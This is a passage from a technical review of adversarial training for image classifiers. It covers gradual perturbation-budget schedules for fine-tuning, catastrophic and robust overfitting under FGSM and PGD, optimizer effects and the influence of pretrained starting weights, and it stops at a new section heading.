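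Ngnawé and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to the difficulty of the task for a given backbone, but dataset size probably explains part of them. The training sets contain 14,649 images for Caltech256, 6,922 for Cars and 3,334 for Aircraft, so the three networks started to learn after about 146,000, 173,000 and at least 100,000 perturbed images. Most of the threefold difference in epochs disappears when training is measured in images. Size can't explain all the differences, because Swin ended with higher clean accuracy on CUB than on Dogs, while ViT, trained on the same images, ended with higher clean accuracy on Dogs.

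The number of images per epoch also helps explain why a delay like this could go unnoticed in training from scratch. Thirty epochs of Aircraft contain about as many images as two epochs of CIFAR-10. Losing two epochs would matter little in a 100-epoch run from scratch, but the same delay takes up more than half of a fine-tuning run on a small dataset.

### Why the correlation doesn't settle the cause

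The correlation between the delay and the loss of accuracy was above 90%. Ngnawé and colleagues think the delay probably causes the loss by leaving less time to learn, but they list the mechanism as an open question, which the correlation can't settle.

Delay and final accuracy are both read from the same accuracy curve. A run that never passes 5% has the longest possible delay and, by definition, a very low final accuracy. Anything that slows learning throughout training would also make a run cross the threshold late and finish low, even if crossing late did no harm itself. The dataset and the perturbation budget ε also affect both quantities. A larger ε, for example, makes the task harder at both epoch 5 and epoch 50.

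A late start could plausibly do damage by itself, however. Ngnawé and colleagues trained every network for 50 epochs, with a learning rate that followed a cosine curve, falling slowly at first and then quickly. If the rate fell to zero at epoch 50, and ignoring the short warm-up, a network that started learning at epoch 10 still had 61% of the run's total learning rate ahead of it. A network that started at epoch 25 had 18%, and one that started at epoch 30 had only 10%. A late starter would then lose a much larger share of the total learning rate than of the epochs. Training with the same fixed budget for 200 epochs, or keeping the learning rate high until accuracy starts to rise, would test this.

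### Raising the budget in stages

Their remedy, called Epsilon-Scheduling, changes only the training budget. At epoch t the attack uses the budget

$$\varepsilon(t) = \varepsilon_{\text{target}} \cdot \min\Big(1,\; \max\Big(0,\; \frac{t - T_1}{T_2 - T_1}\Big)\Big)$$

The fraction grows from 0 at epoch T₁ to 1 at epoch T₂. The max and min keep it at 0 before T₁ and at 1 after T₂.

They set T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37 for all backbones and datasets. Both values come from Swin on Aircraft, the most severe failure, where standard fine-tuning reached 90% of its final validation accuracy at epoch 11 and the average delay under a fixed budget was about 37 epochs.

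With a target perturbation budget of 4/255, training uses no perturbation until epoch 12, so the network learns the classes through ordinary fine-tuning. The budget then grows by 0.16/255 per epoch, reaching 1.28/255 at epoch 20, 2.88/255 at epoch 30 and 4/255 at epoch 37, where it stays for the rest of the run. Clean accuracy climbs quickly in the first stage and then stays high while robust accuracy rises.

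On Aircraft at 4/255, the schedule raised Swin's clean accuracy from 7.7% to 73.8% and its robust accuracy from 4.8% to 32.0%. The table gives averages over the four supervised backbones, with the fixed budget first and the schedule second.

| Dataset | Clean, 4/255 | Robust, 4/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.5% → 66.0% | 3.8% → 23.6% | 2.5% → 61.0% | 1.8% → 15.8% |
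| Cars | 36.7% → 79.3% | 20.2% → 34.8% | 5.9% → 72.2% | 2.9% → 19.2% |
| CUB | 60.2% → 77.7% | 30.9% → 32.5% | 24.8% → 69.9% | 6.7% → 16.0% |
| Dogs | 61.1% → 72.7% | 24.6% → 20.6% | 27.3% → 59.3% | 7.2% → 7.8% |
| Caltech256 | 74.7% → 82.5% | 50.1% → 48.6% | 56.8% → 76.4% | 29.6% → 32.6% |

Clean accuracy rose in all 60 comparisons of backbone, dataset and budget. So did expected robustness, the paper's own measure, which averages accuracy over all budgets up to the target. Robust accuracy at the target itself is a different matter. It fell in 9 of 30 comparisons at 4/255, all of them with supervised backbones. On Dogs it fell for all four, and ConvNeXt dropped from 31.6% to 26.3%. ResNet-50 on Caltech256 dropped from 40.0% to 34.7%. At 8/255 it fell in 3 of 30, one of them by a few hundredths of a point. (The paper's text counts two.)

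So the schedule helps in runs that would otherwise fail, but where a fixed budget already works, it mostly raises clean accuracy and lowers robustness. On Dogs, for example, the fixed budget gives higher accuracy under a 4/255 attack. The schedule can also fix a failing run only partially. On Aircraft, it raised ViT's clean accuracy from 6.4% to 58.6%, but robust accuracy reached only 13.2%.

A weak test attack doesn't explain the gains. Ngnawé and colleagues tested Swin on Aircraft and Cars with the full AutoAttack, and the scheduled networks' robust accuracy was at most 1.2 points lower than under APGD. On Aircraft at 4/255, it was 31.4% under AutoAttack and 32.0% under APGD.

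The schedule also changed which architecture looked better. At 8/255, Swin had higher robust accuracy than ConvNeXt on all five datasets with a fixed budget, but lower on all five with the schedule. The reversal was starkest on CUB, where the schedule raised ConvNeXt from 2.3% to 24.3% and Swin from 13.6% to 21.1%. A benchmark at 8/255 could therefore rank these two backbones either way, depending on how its designers set ε during training. The fixed-budget ranking would mostly reflect which network got stuck less often.

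### The same average budget, in a different order

Ablations, which change one part of a method at a time, make it unlikely that the schedule helps simply because it uses weaker attacks. Its budget averages half the target over 50 epochs. Ngnawé and colleagues tried three other schedules that also average about half the target: a random budget drawn each epoch from between zero and the target, a linear increase over the whole run, and a jump from zero to the full target at epoch 25. These are the results for Swin on Cars.

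| Training budget | Clean, 4/255 | Robust, 4/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the target | 60.2% | 31.9% | 6.5% | 3.2% |
| Random each epoch | 70.9% | 35.3% | 53.7% | 11.3% |
| Straight ramp, epochs 0 to 50 | 82.3% | 40.3% | 75.4% | 19.9% |
| Schedule, ramp from 12 to 37 | 84.7% | 43.2% | 78.0% | 23.5% |
| Jump at epoch 25 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The last four plans use equally strong attacks on average, and their clean accuracy at 4/255 runs from 0.8% to 84.7%. The order of the budgets clearly matters. (The figures for the fixed budget come from the ablations. The main results give 13.2% clean accuracy for the same case at 8/255, so differences of a few points may mean little.)

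Random budgets did worse on harder tasks. On Aircraft at 4/255, Swin's clean accuracy was 30.1% with random budgets and 73.8% with the schedule, while the CLIP ConvNeXt's was 7.1% with random budgets and 81.7% with the schedule. Ngnawé and colleagues explain that random draws are likely to bring large perturbations early, before the network has learned the classes.

The most informative failure came from jumping abruptly to a large perturbation at epoch 25. By then the network had trained on clean images for half the run, long enough to learn the task well, but its validation accuracy fell back to its starting level and never recovered. A jump at epoch 12 also failed, with 1.9% clean accuracy at 4/255. A jump at epoch 5 did slightly better than a fixed budget at 4/255 but failed at 8/255. A sudden large perturbation can therefore wipe out what a network has already learned, so training time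 lost to a late start can't be the whole cause of suboptimal transfer.

The published schedule wasn't the best one for robustness. On Cars at 4/255, a ramp from epoch 5 to epoch 25 gave Swin 48.6% robust accuracy, 5.4 points more than the default, but lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points. Ending the ramp later reduced robust accuracy. With a start at epoch 12, it was 47.3% when the ramp ended at epoch 30, 43.2% at epoch 37 (the default) and 35.8% at epoch 50. The cosine learning rate may also contribute to this drop. Only about 3% of the learning rate, summed over training, remains after epoch 37, so very little learning happens at full perturbation strength under the default schedule.

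Ngnawé and colleagues also tried choosing T₁ automatically. Training starts without an attack, and once validation accuracy stops improving, the attack ramps up until the end of the run. This avoided failure in all the cases they tried but gave less robustness than the hand-set schedule. On Aircraft at 4/255, ConvNeXt reached 31.6% robust accuracy instead of 38.0%.

### Robust backbones start without the delay

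Adversarial fine-tuning on a hard task does not always need a schedule. Ngnawé and colleagues repeated the experiments with robust versions of the four supervised architectures on Aircraft, Cars and Caltech256. The table shows their clean and robust accuracy on Aircraft at 4/255.

| Architecture | Standard, fixed ε | Standard, schedule | Robust, fixed ε | Robust, schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 6.4% / 2.8% | 58.6% / 13.2% | 63.0% / 43.3% | 63.5% / 34.8% |
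| Swin-Base | 7.7% / 4.8% | 73.8% / 32.0% | 74.0% / 56.5% | 77.2% / 49.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 7.6% / 4.5% | 78.4% / 38.0% | 78.3% / 62.0% | 80.2% / 49.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 8.4% / 2.9% | 53.1% / 11.1% | 63.1% / 41.8% | 66.5% / 36.2% |

With a fixed budget, every robust backbone learned the task and every standard one failed. Both kinds start with a random head, so the untrained head alone can't cause the failure, and something about standard features under attack must contribute.

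On Aircraft, the schedule raised the clean accuracy of robust backbones by 0.5 to 3.4 points but cut their robust accuracy by 5.6 to 12.3 points. The early epochs without an attack probably erode robustness that the backbone already had. The loss in robust accuracy was smaller on Caltech256, where ConvNeXt lost 0.2 points at 4/255 and gained 2.7 points of clean accuracy.

These results narrow Hua and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial fine-tuning needs a robust backbone. They had found that standard backbones did much worse at 8/255, with all their parameter-efficient methods staying below 20% robust accuracy on Caltech256. Full fine-tuning with a schedule can bring a standard ConvNeXt or Swin to about the clean accuracy that the robust version reaches with a fixed budget. A gap in robust accuracy remains, and on Aircraft it is 24 to 31 points.

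Results depend on the new task as well as the backbone. On Imagenette, an easy dataset of ten ImageNet classes, the standard ConvNeXt reached 94.8% clean and 68.9% robust accuracy at 8/255 with a fixed budget, but on Aircraft it ended at 1.6% clean accuracy. Pretraining had already covered Imagenette's ten classes, so the network had little left to learn during adversarial fine-tuning.

### Warm-up in training from scratch

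Adversarial training from scratch can also stall at the start. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* that large adversarial budgets keep randomly initialized networks on an "initial plateau", and that some runs end as constant classifiers.

A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose each image x has a label y of +1 or −1 and the classifier scores it by w·x. The strongest attack of size ε lowers the margin from y(w·x) to y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. But y(w·x) cannot exceed ‖w‖₁ times the largest absolute value in x. Once ε is at least that large, no weights can give a positive margin, and the best option is to set them all to zero, which makes the classifier ignore the image. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues proved a similar result for linear classifiers with several classes. The proof doesn't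 extend to deep networks, and 8/255 is far below the largest value in an ordinary image, so the argument illustrates the problem but doesn't predict the ε at which it begins.

Researchers training models from scratch found related remedies. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues raised and lowered the perturbation budget ε in cycles, with a warm-up, which improved robust accuracy and reduced sensitivity to the learning rate. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports that adversarial training with large budgets could not lower the loss enough when it started from random weights, even on the training images, but could when it started from weights trained at a smaller budget. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) uses half the budget in the early epochs for the same reason.

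At ordinary budgets, however, residual networks trained from scratch gained almost nothing from warm-up. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) raised ε linearly from zero to 8/255 over the first 10, 15 or 20 of 110 epochs on CIFAR-10. ResNet-18 had 48.5% accuracy under AutoAttack without warm-up and 48.2% to 48.5% with it. A wide residual network had 52.2% without warm-up and 51.7% to 52.1% with it. By comparison, a slightly different weight decay (a penalty on large weights) could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points in the same paper.

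Vision transformers gained more from warm-up, at least on a small dataset. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) trained XCiT-N12, a small transformer, from scratch on 100 ImageNet classes at 4/255. The network struggled in the first few epochs. A 20-epoch warm-up raised clean accuracy from 48.5% to 56.1% and robust accuracy from 30.5% to 34.9%. They suggested that warm-up helps networks that have few built-in assumptions about images, such as the one in CNNs that nearby pixels belong together.

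On full ImageNet, the benefit of warm-up nearly vanished. A 10-epoch warm-up added only 0.3 points of clean accuracy and 0.7 points under AutoAttack for the larger XCiT-S12. Lighter data augmentation then added 9.4 points under AutoAttack. ConvNeXt-Tiny, a CNN, collapsed to 0.08% accuracy with or without warm-up when trained with the heavy augmentation and small weight decay of its original recipe. With light augmentation and a larger weight decay, it reached 71.6% clean and 44.4% robust accuracy. Debenedetti and colleagues had thus already shown that a good architecture can appear untrainable under a poor training recipe.

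In fine-tuning, the schedule helped both families. ResNet-50's clean accuracy, averaged over the five datasets, rose from 37.3% to 67.8% at 4/255, and its robust accuracy rose from 17.0% to 20.1%. Robust accuracy rose by 16.4 points on Cars and 8.2 on Aircraft but fell by 5.3 on Caltech256. ResNet-50 still gained far more than the residual networks of Pang and colleagues, which goes against a rule that warm-up helps transformers and not ResNets.

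But the two kinds of experiment differ in warm-up length and amount of training as well as in starting weights. Pang and colleagues finished their warm-ups within the first fifth of training, whereas the fine-tuning schedule reaches the target budget after three quarters of it. When Ngnawé and colleagues used a short ramp over the first 12 epochs, Swin's clean accuracy on Cars at 4/255 rose only from 60.2% to 67.7%. Pang and colleagues also trained on 5.5 million perturbed images, 33 times as many as a fixed-budget run on Aircraft uses. Their networks reached 82.5% and 86.1% clean accuracy without warm-up, so there was no failure for it to fix. Together, the results suggest that gradual budgets help when the early plateau takes up a large part of the run, and that small datasets and standard backbones make this common.

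### Did ConvNeXt fail because of its recipe?

The strongest reason for doubt comes from ConvNeXt-Base, which ended at 7.6% clean accuracy on Aircraft with a fixed budget of 4/255. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* used the same public weights and dataset, also with a fixed budget of 4/255 and 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, but there this backbone ranked fifth of 80 with TRADES. The two papers share several authors, including Ngnawé and Heuillet, so each group probably knew the other's methods.

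The contradiction may be smaller than it looks, because the benchmark's scores pool six datasets and the paper gives no separate score for this backbone on Aircraft. With TRADES, the backbone averaged 57% over all datasets and test conditions. It could have reached that average even with a score of zero on Aircraft, by averaging 68% on the other five datasets. Even so, the benchmark shows that fixed budgets can work with very little data. On its land-use dataset, the best configuration exceeded 80% accuracy under all five test conditions after training on 71,400 perturbed images, fewer than any of the three networks above had seen when it began to learn. That task may be easy, though, since it has just 21 classes.

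If the recipe does explain the difference, there are three main candidates. Neither paper separates them, so what follows is inference.

The choice of learning rate is the most likely explanation. Ngnawé and colleagues gave each search 30 minutes, and Heuillet and colleagues gave each 140, although on slower hardware. Both used a search method that stops weak trials early. If every trial stays near chance for 30 epochs, the search may discard learning rates that would eventually succeed. Ngnawé and colleagues also selected by clean accuracy, which stays flat during the delay, while the benchmark selected by training loss, which may start to move sooner. The scheduled runs by Ngnawé and colleagues reused the learning rates chosen for the fixed budget, which makes the schedule's gains more impressive because it had no tuning of its own. ConvNeXt's scheduled run reached 78.4% on Aircraft, so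 the chosen rate could work with a schedule. The same rate might still have been wrong for a fixed budget. The from-scratch experiments of Liu, Salzmann and colleagues support this possibility, because schedules made training less sensitive to the learning rate.

The second possible cause of the delay is the head's learning rate. The benchmark tuned it separately, while Ngnawé and colleagues searched for a single rate for the head and backbone, which could be too low for the head or too high for the backbone. This could well lengthen the delay, but it is unlikely to be the full explanation, because robust backbones learned Aircraft with an equally untrained head, and the abrupt jump at epoch 12 destroyed a network whose head had already been trained.

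The third candidate is the clean term in TRADES, which gives the network clean images to learn from, as the schedule's opening stage does. It probably isn't decisive for ConvNeXt, because in the benchmark the same weights averaged 50% and came 12th of 80 with classic adversarial training, the loss that Ngnawé and colleagues used. It may matter much more for other networks, such as ViT-Small, which averaged 9% with the classic loss, less than a third of its average with TRADES. Because that average includes accuracy on clean images, such a low figure suggests that the network failed on most of the datasets, and some of those runs may have been stuck in the way Ngnawé and colleagues describe.

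A small experiment could separate these causes by fine-tuning ConvNeXt on Aircraft with one or two learning rates and with the classic loss or TRADES, tuning each combination equally well, and recording when accuracy first rises. If a well-tuned classic run with a fixed budget starts learning promptly, much of the delay reported for this backbone came from the search. If only the TRADES runs do, the classic runs lacked a clean training signal, which a schedule can also provide.

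## Experiments on training dynamics: overfitting and collapse

A network trained from scratch can start to learn on time and still lose its robustness later, through either catastrophic or robust overfitting. In catastrophic overfitting, a network trained with the one-step FGSM attack suddenly loses almost all its accuracy against PGD. In robust overfitting, accuracy on attacked test images declines slowly through a long run, even as accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Fine-tuning experiments have shown less of both, but they have covered only short runs and few backbones.

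### How FGSM training collapses from scratch

Training with FGSM takes several times less compute than training with PGD, because the attack takes only one step. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained a network with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It reached 85.2% clean accuracy but 0.0% under a 50-step PGD attack. They called this failure catastrophic overfitting, because the network had adapted to one weak attack and could not resist stronger ones.

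Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed a ResNet-18 through the collapse. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while its accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Anyone monitoring only FGSM accuracy would have thought the network had improved.

FGSM is the strongest possible attack if the gradient of the loss is the same everywhere within ε of the image, or in other words if the loss is locally linear. To measure how nearly this holds, Andriushchenko and Flammarion defined gradient alignment:

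$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\big]$$

Here η is random noise with each entry between −ε and ε. A value of 1 means the loss is locally linear, and a value near 0 means the gradient at the clean image poorly predicts the gradient nearby. During the collapse, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. From then on, FGSM produced nearly harmless perturbations, so training on them no longer made the network more robust to harmful ones.

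Even a network with a single convolutional layer and four filters collapsed in this way. One of its filters had become an edge detector that amplifies noise, and setting that filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

### Random starts and gradient alignment

Wong and colleagues' remedy was to start each attack from a random point. The attack adds uniform noise between −ε and ε to every pixel value, takes one FGSM step and clips the total perturbation to the same range. With a step of 10/255, this raised accuracy under PGD from zero to 46.1%. Training with seven-step PGD reached 50.7% but took more than five times as long.

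Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a random start helps because it makes the final perturbation shorter on average, not because of the randomness itself. The loss is closer to linear over a shorter distance. Plain FGSM with its step reduced to 7/255 did about as well, at 45.4% against 45.6% for the random start, both with early stopping. On CIFAR-10, the random start raised the largest workable budget only from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was zero again. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that in long runs, a random start delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70 but did not prevent it.

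Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the loss that grows as gradient alignment falls. It prevented collapse at budgets up to 32/255 and in runs of up to 200 epochs, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM. Researchers have since tried other approaches. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes switching to PGD for a few batches whenever collapse occurs, and *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) lists methods that learn the starting perturbation or leave out the clipping.

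### FGSM fine-tuning from a robust backbone

Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, tested whether fine-tuning needs any of these remedies. They fine-tuned a robust Swin-B backbone, pretrained on ImageNet at 4/255, on Caltech256 for 40 epochs with either plain FGSM or seven-step PGD. The table shows peak accuracy across epochs under ten-step PGD. The gap is the number of points lost by training with FGSM instead of PGD.

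| Budget | Full: PGD | Full: FGSM | Gap | Linear probe: PGD | Linear probe: FGSM | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 72.2% | 72.6% | −0.4 | 80.2% | 80.2% | 0.0 |
| 4/255 | 64.5% | 63.6% | 0.9 | 71.4% | 71.3% | 0.1 |
| 8/255 | 50.4% | 50.1% | 0.3 | 53.4% | 52.3% | 1.1 |
| 12/255 | 40.9% | 37.7% | 3.2 | – | – | – |
| 16/255 | 34.5% | 24.5% | 10.0 | 31.1% | 27.2% | 3.8 |
| 24/255 | 2.9% | 9.1% | −6.2 | 17.8% | 11.9% | 5.9 |
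| 32/255 | – | – | – | 10.9% | 5.0% | 5.9 |

At the usual budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, full fine-tuning with FGSM lost less than one point and never collapsed. Results were similar on four other datasets. Averaged over all five datasets and four fine-tuning methods, Swin-B lost 0.4 points at 4/255 and 1.4 at 8/255. A ViT-B lost 1.9 points at 8/255. Zhao and Bagchi also ran AutoAttack on two of the datasets and found similar results, with average gaps of at most half a point, so the FGSM-trained networks had not just learned to resist PGD.

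Training with FGSM took about a quarter as long as training with seven-step PGD. PGD needs eight gradient computations, seven for the attack and one for the weight update, while FGSM needs two. Averaged over the four methods, training Swin-B on Caltech256 took a little over 3 hours with FGSM, down from almost 13.

Random starts and GradAlign, which are used to prevent collapse when training from scratch, did not improve robust accuracy here because plain FGSM did not collapse. At 8/255 on Caltech256, robust accuracy averaged 53.7% with plain FGSM, 53.3% with a random start and 53.7% with GradAlign, which took 51% more time than plain FGSM.

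Training fewer weights made FGSM even more stable. Adapters stayed stable up to 12/255, bias-only tuning up to 16/255, and linear probing up to 32/255, the largest budget tested. Zhao and Bagchi suggest that limiting how much the features can change acts as regularization. The four-filter network makes this plausible, because a linear probe cannot create a noise-amplifying filter in a frozen backbone.

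However, a network can train stably and still not be useful. At a budget of 32/255, the linear probe trained with FGSM had only 5.0% robust accuracy, less than half that of the probe trained with PGD. Zhao and Bagchi attribute this gap to FGSM being the weaker attack. They found that as the budget grew, FGSM and PGD perturbations pointed in increasingly different directions and FGSM raised the loss by less than PGD did.

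### Where full fine-tuning begins to collapse

Zhao and Bagchi write in one passage that FGSM begins to overfit at 12/255, and in another that catastrophic overfitting becomes a problem at 16/255. These statements are consistent because the table reports each run at its best epoch. At 12/255, the training curves show a collapse, but the network had already reached 37.7% robust accuracy, only 3.2 points below PGD. At 16/255, even the best epoch was 10 points below PGD.

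Collapse therefore begins at 12/255 or at some untested budget between 8/255 and 12/255, and it seriously damages the best checkpoint by 16/255. The lower figure matters more to anyone who keeps the final weights. Those who save the best checkpoint can train at 12/255 with a modest loss of accuracy, provided they monitor accuracy with PGD, not just FGSM.

The peak gap alone can't show whether a run collapsed. Bias-only tuning at 16/255 had a gap of 11.2 points, larger than that of full fine-tuning, yet its training curve showed no collapse.

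At 24/255, full fine-tuning failed in a different way. The network trained with PGD had 2.94% accuracy both on clean images and under attack, which is consistent with it predicting the same class for every image. Even a robust backbone can fail to learn the new task if the perturbation budget is large enough.

### What made the fine-tuned network stable?

Zhao and Bagchi conclude that FGSM is more stable in fine-tuning than in training from scratch. Their from-scratch run, on Caltech256 at 8/255, ended with almost no accuracy under PGD, but it used a ResNet-50 because training a transformer from scratch would have taken too much compute. The from-scratch and fine-tuning runs therefore differ in architecture as well as starting weights, and either could explain the difference in stability.

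To bridge this gap, they cite three papers as showing that transformers also collapse when trained from scratch. But in one of them, Shao and colleagues started adversarial training from standard ImageNet weights. Any collapse in that experiment would be evidence about fine-tuning a standard backbone, and would suggest that pretraining alone doesn't prevent collapse under FGSM training.

FGSM training from scratch is also often stable at a perturbation budget of 4/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found no collapse on CIFAR-10 up to 6/255, or on ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255. The evidence for a contrast between fine-tuning and training from scratch therefore comes mainly from results at 8/255.

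The fine-tuning runs may also have been too short to show a late collapse. Zhao and Bagchi trained on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs, while the ResNet-18 that Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained from scratch on the same dataset did not collapse until about epoch 23. On Caltech256, 40 epochs of fine-tuning were enough to reveal collapse at 12/255, but a longer run might reveal it at 8/255 too.

Zhao and Bagchi fine-tuned only robust backbones, so their result does not extend to standard ones. After robust pretraining, a network's loss may already be close to linear around each image. This can't fully explain their result, because randomly initialized networks also start that way. The ResNet-18 had a gradient alignment of 0.85 before training and still collapsed. Standard backbones can also spend much of a run learning almost nothing, even with a multi-step attack. Someone fine-tuning a robust transformer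 at 8/255 can reasonably try plain FGSM first, but there is much less reason to expect it to work with a standard backbone.

### Robust overfitting in long runs

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), who also named catastrophic overfitting, described a slower kind in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, using PGD at 8/255. Its robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end. Clean accuracy rose by half a point over the same period, so monitoring it would not have revealed the problem.

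A network with catastrophic overfitting fails against stronger attacks even on its training images. With robust overfitting, the network keeps improving on attacked training images and fails only on new ones, so a stronger training attack doesn't fix the problem. Rice and colleagues tried weight penalties and several kinds of data augmentation, but none of them alone did better than early stopping (keeping the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy).

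Early stopping also changed the comparison between losses. With the best checkpoint, classic adversarial training reached 57.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly above the 56.6% reported for TRADES, which had seemed a clear advance. The published TRADES result also depended on early stopping. Much of TRADES's advantage in training from scratch came from early stopping, so its large lead in the fine-tuning benchmark needs a separate explanation.

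Ngnawé and colleagues report negligible overfitting of robust accuracy over 50 epochs of fine-tuning, and they used the final weights for all their results. This is encouraging for similar recipes, but it doesn't show that pretraining prevents robust overfitting. Many of their fixed-budget runs had barely begun to learn by halfway, and their scheduled runs trained at the full budget only from epoch 37, so those networks had little time to overfit to full-strength attacks.

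Rice and colleagues also avoided robust overfitting when training from scratch by training for only 50 epochs. They used FGSM with a random start and a learning rate that rose and then fell to zero, and the final network was about as robust as the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run. But 50 epochs isn't always short enough, since on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images, robust accuracy under an ℓ2 attack began to fall after only nine epochs.

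Their ImageNet experiment gives the most direct evidence that starting from robust weights does not prevent later overfitting. They continued training a published robust ResNet-50 on the same ImageNet images at 4/255. Robust accuracy peaked at 37.3% but averaged 14.5% over the last five epochs, although it varied a lot from epoch to epoch. Unlike in fine-tuning, the task stayed the same, so it is unclear whether a robust backbone would overfit as badly on a new task. Zhao and Bagchi trained for at most 40 epochs and reported peak accuracy, so their results would not show any later decline.

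### AdamW on vision transformers

The choice of optimizer can also determine whether adversarial training works. AdamW rescales each weight's step, while stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does not. Muon, a newer optimizer, adjusts each layer's update as a matrix so that no direction dominates. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, compared the three on CIFAR-10 over 100 epochs. The results below are for the best checkpoints of the two vision transformers trained at 8/255.

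| Optimizer | ViT-B, clean | ViT-B, robust | ViT-L, clean | ViT-L, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 64.7% | 31.0% | 70.2% | 34.3% |
| Muon | 60.7% | 30.4% | 60.4% | 31.8% |
| AdamW | 17.9% | 12.1% | 17.0% | 12.9% |

Random guessing would give 10%, so AdamW learned very little. SGD also did poorly when Yan and colleagues trained ViT-L against ℓ1 attacks. The best checkpoint had 24.7% clean accuracy with SGD and 58.0% with Muon. On CNNs, AdamW trained normally, but the resulting models were usually less robust than those trained with SGD.

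Yan and colleagues don't state whether their transformers started from random or pretrained weights, and their pseudocode allows both. The low scores suggest random weights. Their ViT-B, trained with SGD for 100 epochs, had only 31.0% robust accuracy at its best checkpoint. Zhao and Bagchi fine-tuned a robust ViT-B on the same dataset at the same perturbation budget, also with SGD, and reached 59.4% in 20 epochs. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer from standard weights and reached 49.2% under AutoAttack, also in 20 epochs. The AdamW failure is therefore probably a finding about training from scratch.

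Problems with AdamW in adversarial training from scratch don't always carry over to fine-tuning. Hua and colleagues used AdamW for the robust Swin that reached 59.1% on CIFAR-10. AdamW alone probably doesn't explain the failures that Ngnawé and colleagues found with standard backbones, either. They used AdamW throughout, and their standard CNNs and transformers both failed, but their robust transformers learned. Repeating some of the failed runs with SGD would show whether AdamW made them worse.

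The optimizer may also affect robust overfitting. In experiments by Yan and colleagues at 8/255, ViT-B lost 4.8 points of robust accuracy between the best and last checkpoints with SGD and 10.4 with Muon. Their three CNNs lost about 2 to 7 points with SGD and only 1 to 2 with AdamW. The negligible overfitting that Ngnawé and colleagues saw in fine-tuning may therefore be partly due to AdamW as well as to the short runs.

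## Experiments that change only the starting weights

Several researchers have isolated the effect of pretraining by keeping the architecture, data and loss the same and changing only the initial weights. They compared random weights, standard pretrained weights and robust pretrained weights, though often only two of the three.

### Standard pretraining on the same images

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) provide the cleanest comparison of random weights and weights from standard training in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*. They trained six networks adversarially on ImageNet at 4/255 for 50 epochs, once from random weights and once from a classifier already trained on ImageNet without attacks. Pretraining added no new images or labels, but it increased the total compute.

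Three of the six networks were a ConvNeXt, a ViT and an isotropic ConvNeXt, which uses convolutions but keeps one resolution throughout, like a ViT. In all three, the first layer cuts the image into separate patches. The other three were the same networks with that layer replaced by a convolutional stem, which is a few small, overlapping filters. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

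| Network | Random start | Standard start | Robust gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 64.0% / 37.1% | 69.4% / 41.6% | 4.5 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, convolutional stem | 64.2% / 37.6% | 69.1% / 42.2% | 4.6 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-Small | 60.5% / 31.7% | 68.0% / 38.9% | 7.2 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-Small, convolutional stem | 62.1% / 33.5% | 69.5% / 41.8% | 8.3 |
| ViT-Small | 61.5% / 31.8% | 66.8% / 39.1% | 7.3 |
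| ViT-Small, convolutional stem | 62.8% / 34.4% | 71.2% / 44.3% | 9.9 |

Starting from standard rather than random weights improved every network, but it also changed their ranking. With convolutional stems, ConvNeXt beat ViT by 3.2 points from random weights and lost to it by 2.1 points from standard ones. Three of the 15 pairs of networks switched order. Singh and colleagues give one figure per network, so the smaller reversals could be noise. Still, the results are direct evidence that starting weights alone can change an architecture ranking.

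The starting weights also changed which training recipe worked best. Bai and colleagues and Debenedetti and colleagues had found that heavy data augmentation could ruin adversarial training from random weights, and ConvNeXt failed that way here too. From standard pretrained weights, heavy augmentation worked from the first epoch and raised ConvNeXt-Tiny's robust accuracy from 41.6% to 46.5%. It did almost nothing for ViT-Small in 50 epochs, but with 300 epochs ViT-Small reached 44.0%. Advice to keep augmentation light, though good for training from random weights, can therefore be bad for fine-tuning pretrained ones.

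Training from random weights can also work better than the table suggests. Debenedetti and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-Tiny from random weights to 44.4%, higher than the same model reached here from standard weights with light augmentation. Starting from standard weights gave a better result only with heavy augmentation. Their adversarial training did use more computation, with 220 passes through the network per image instead of 150. On a dataset as large as ImageNet, a good training recipe can apparently make up for random weights.

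### Does a standard start hurt on small datasets?

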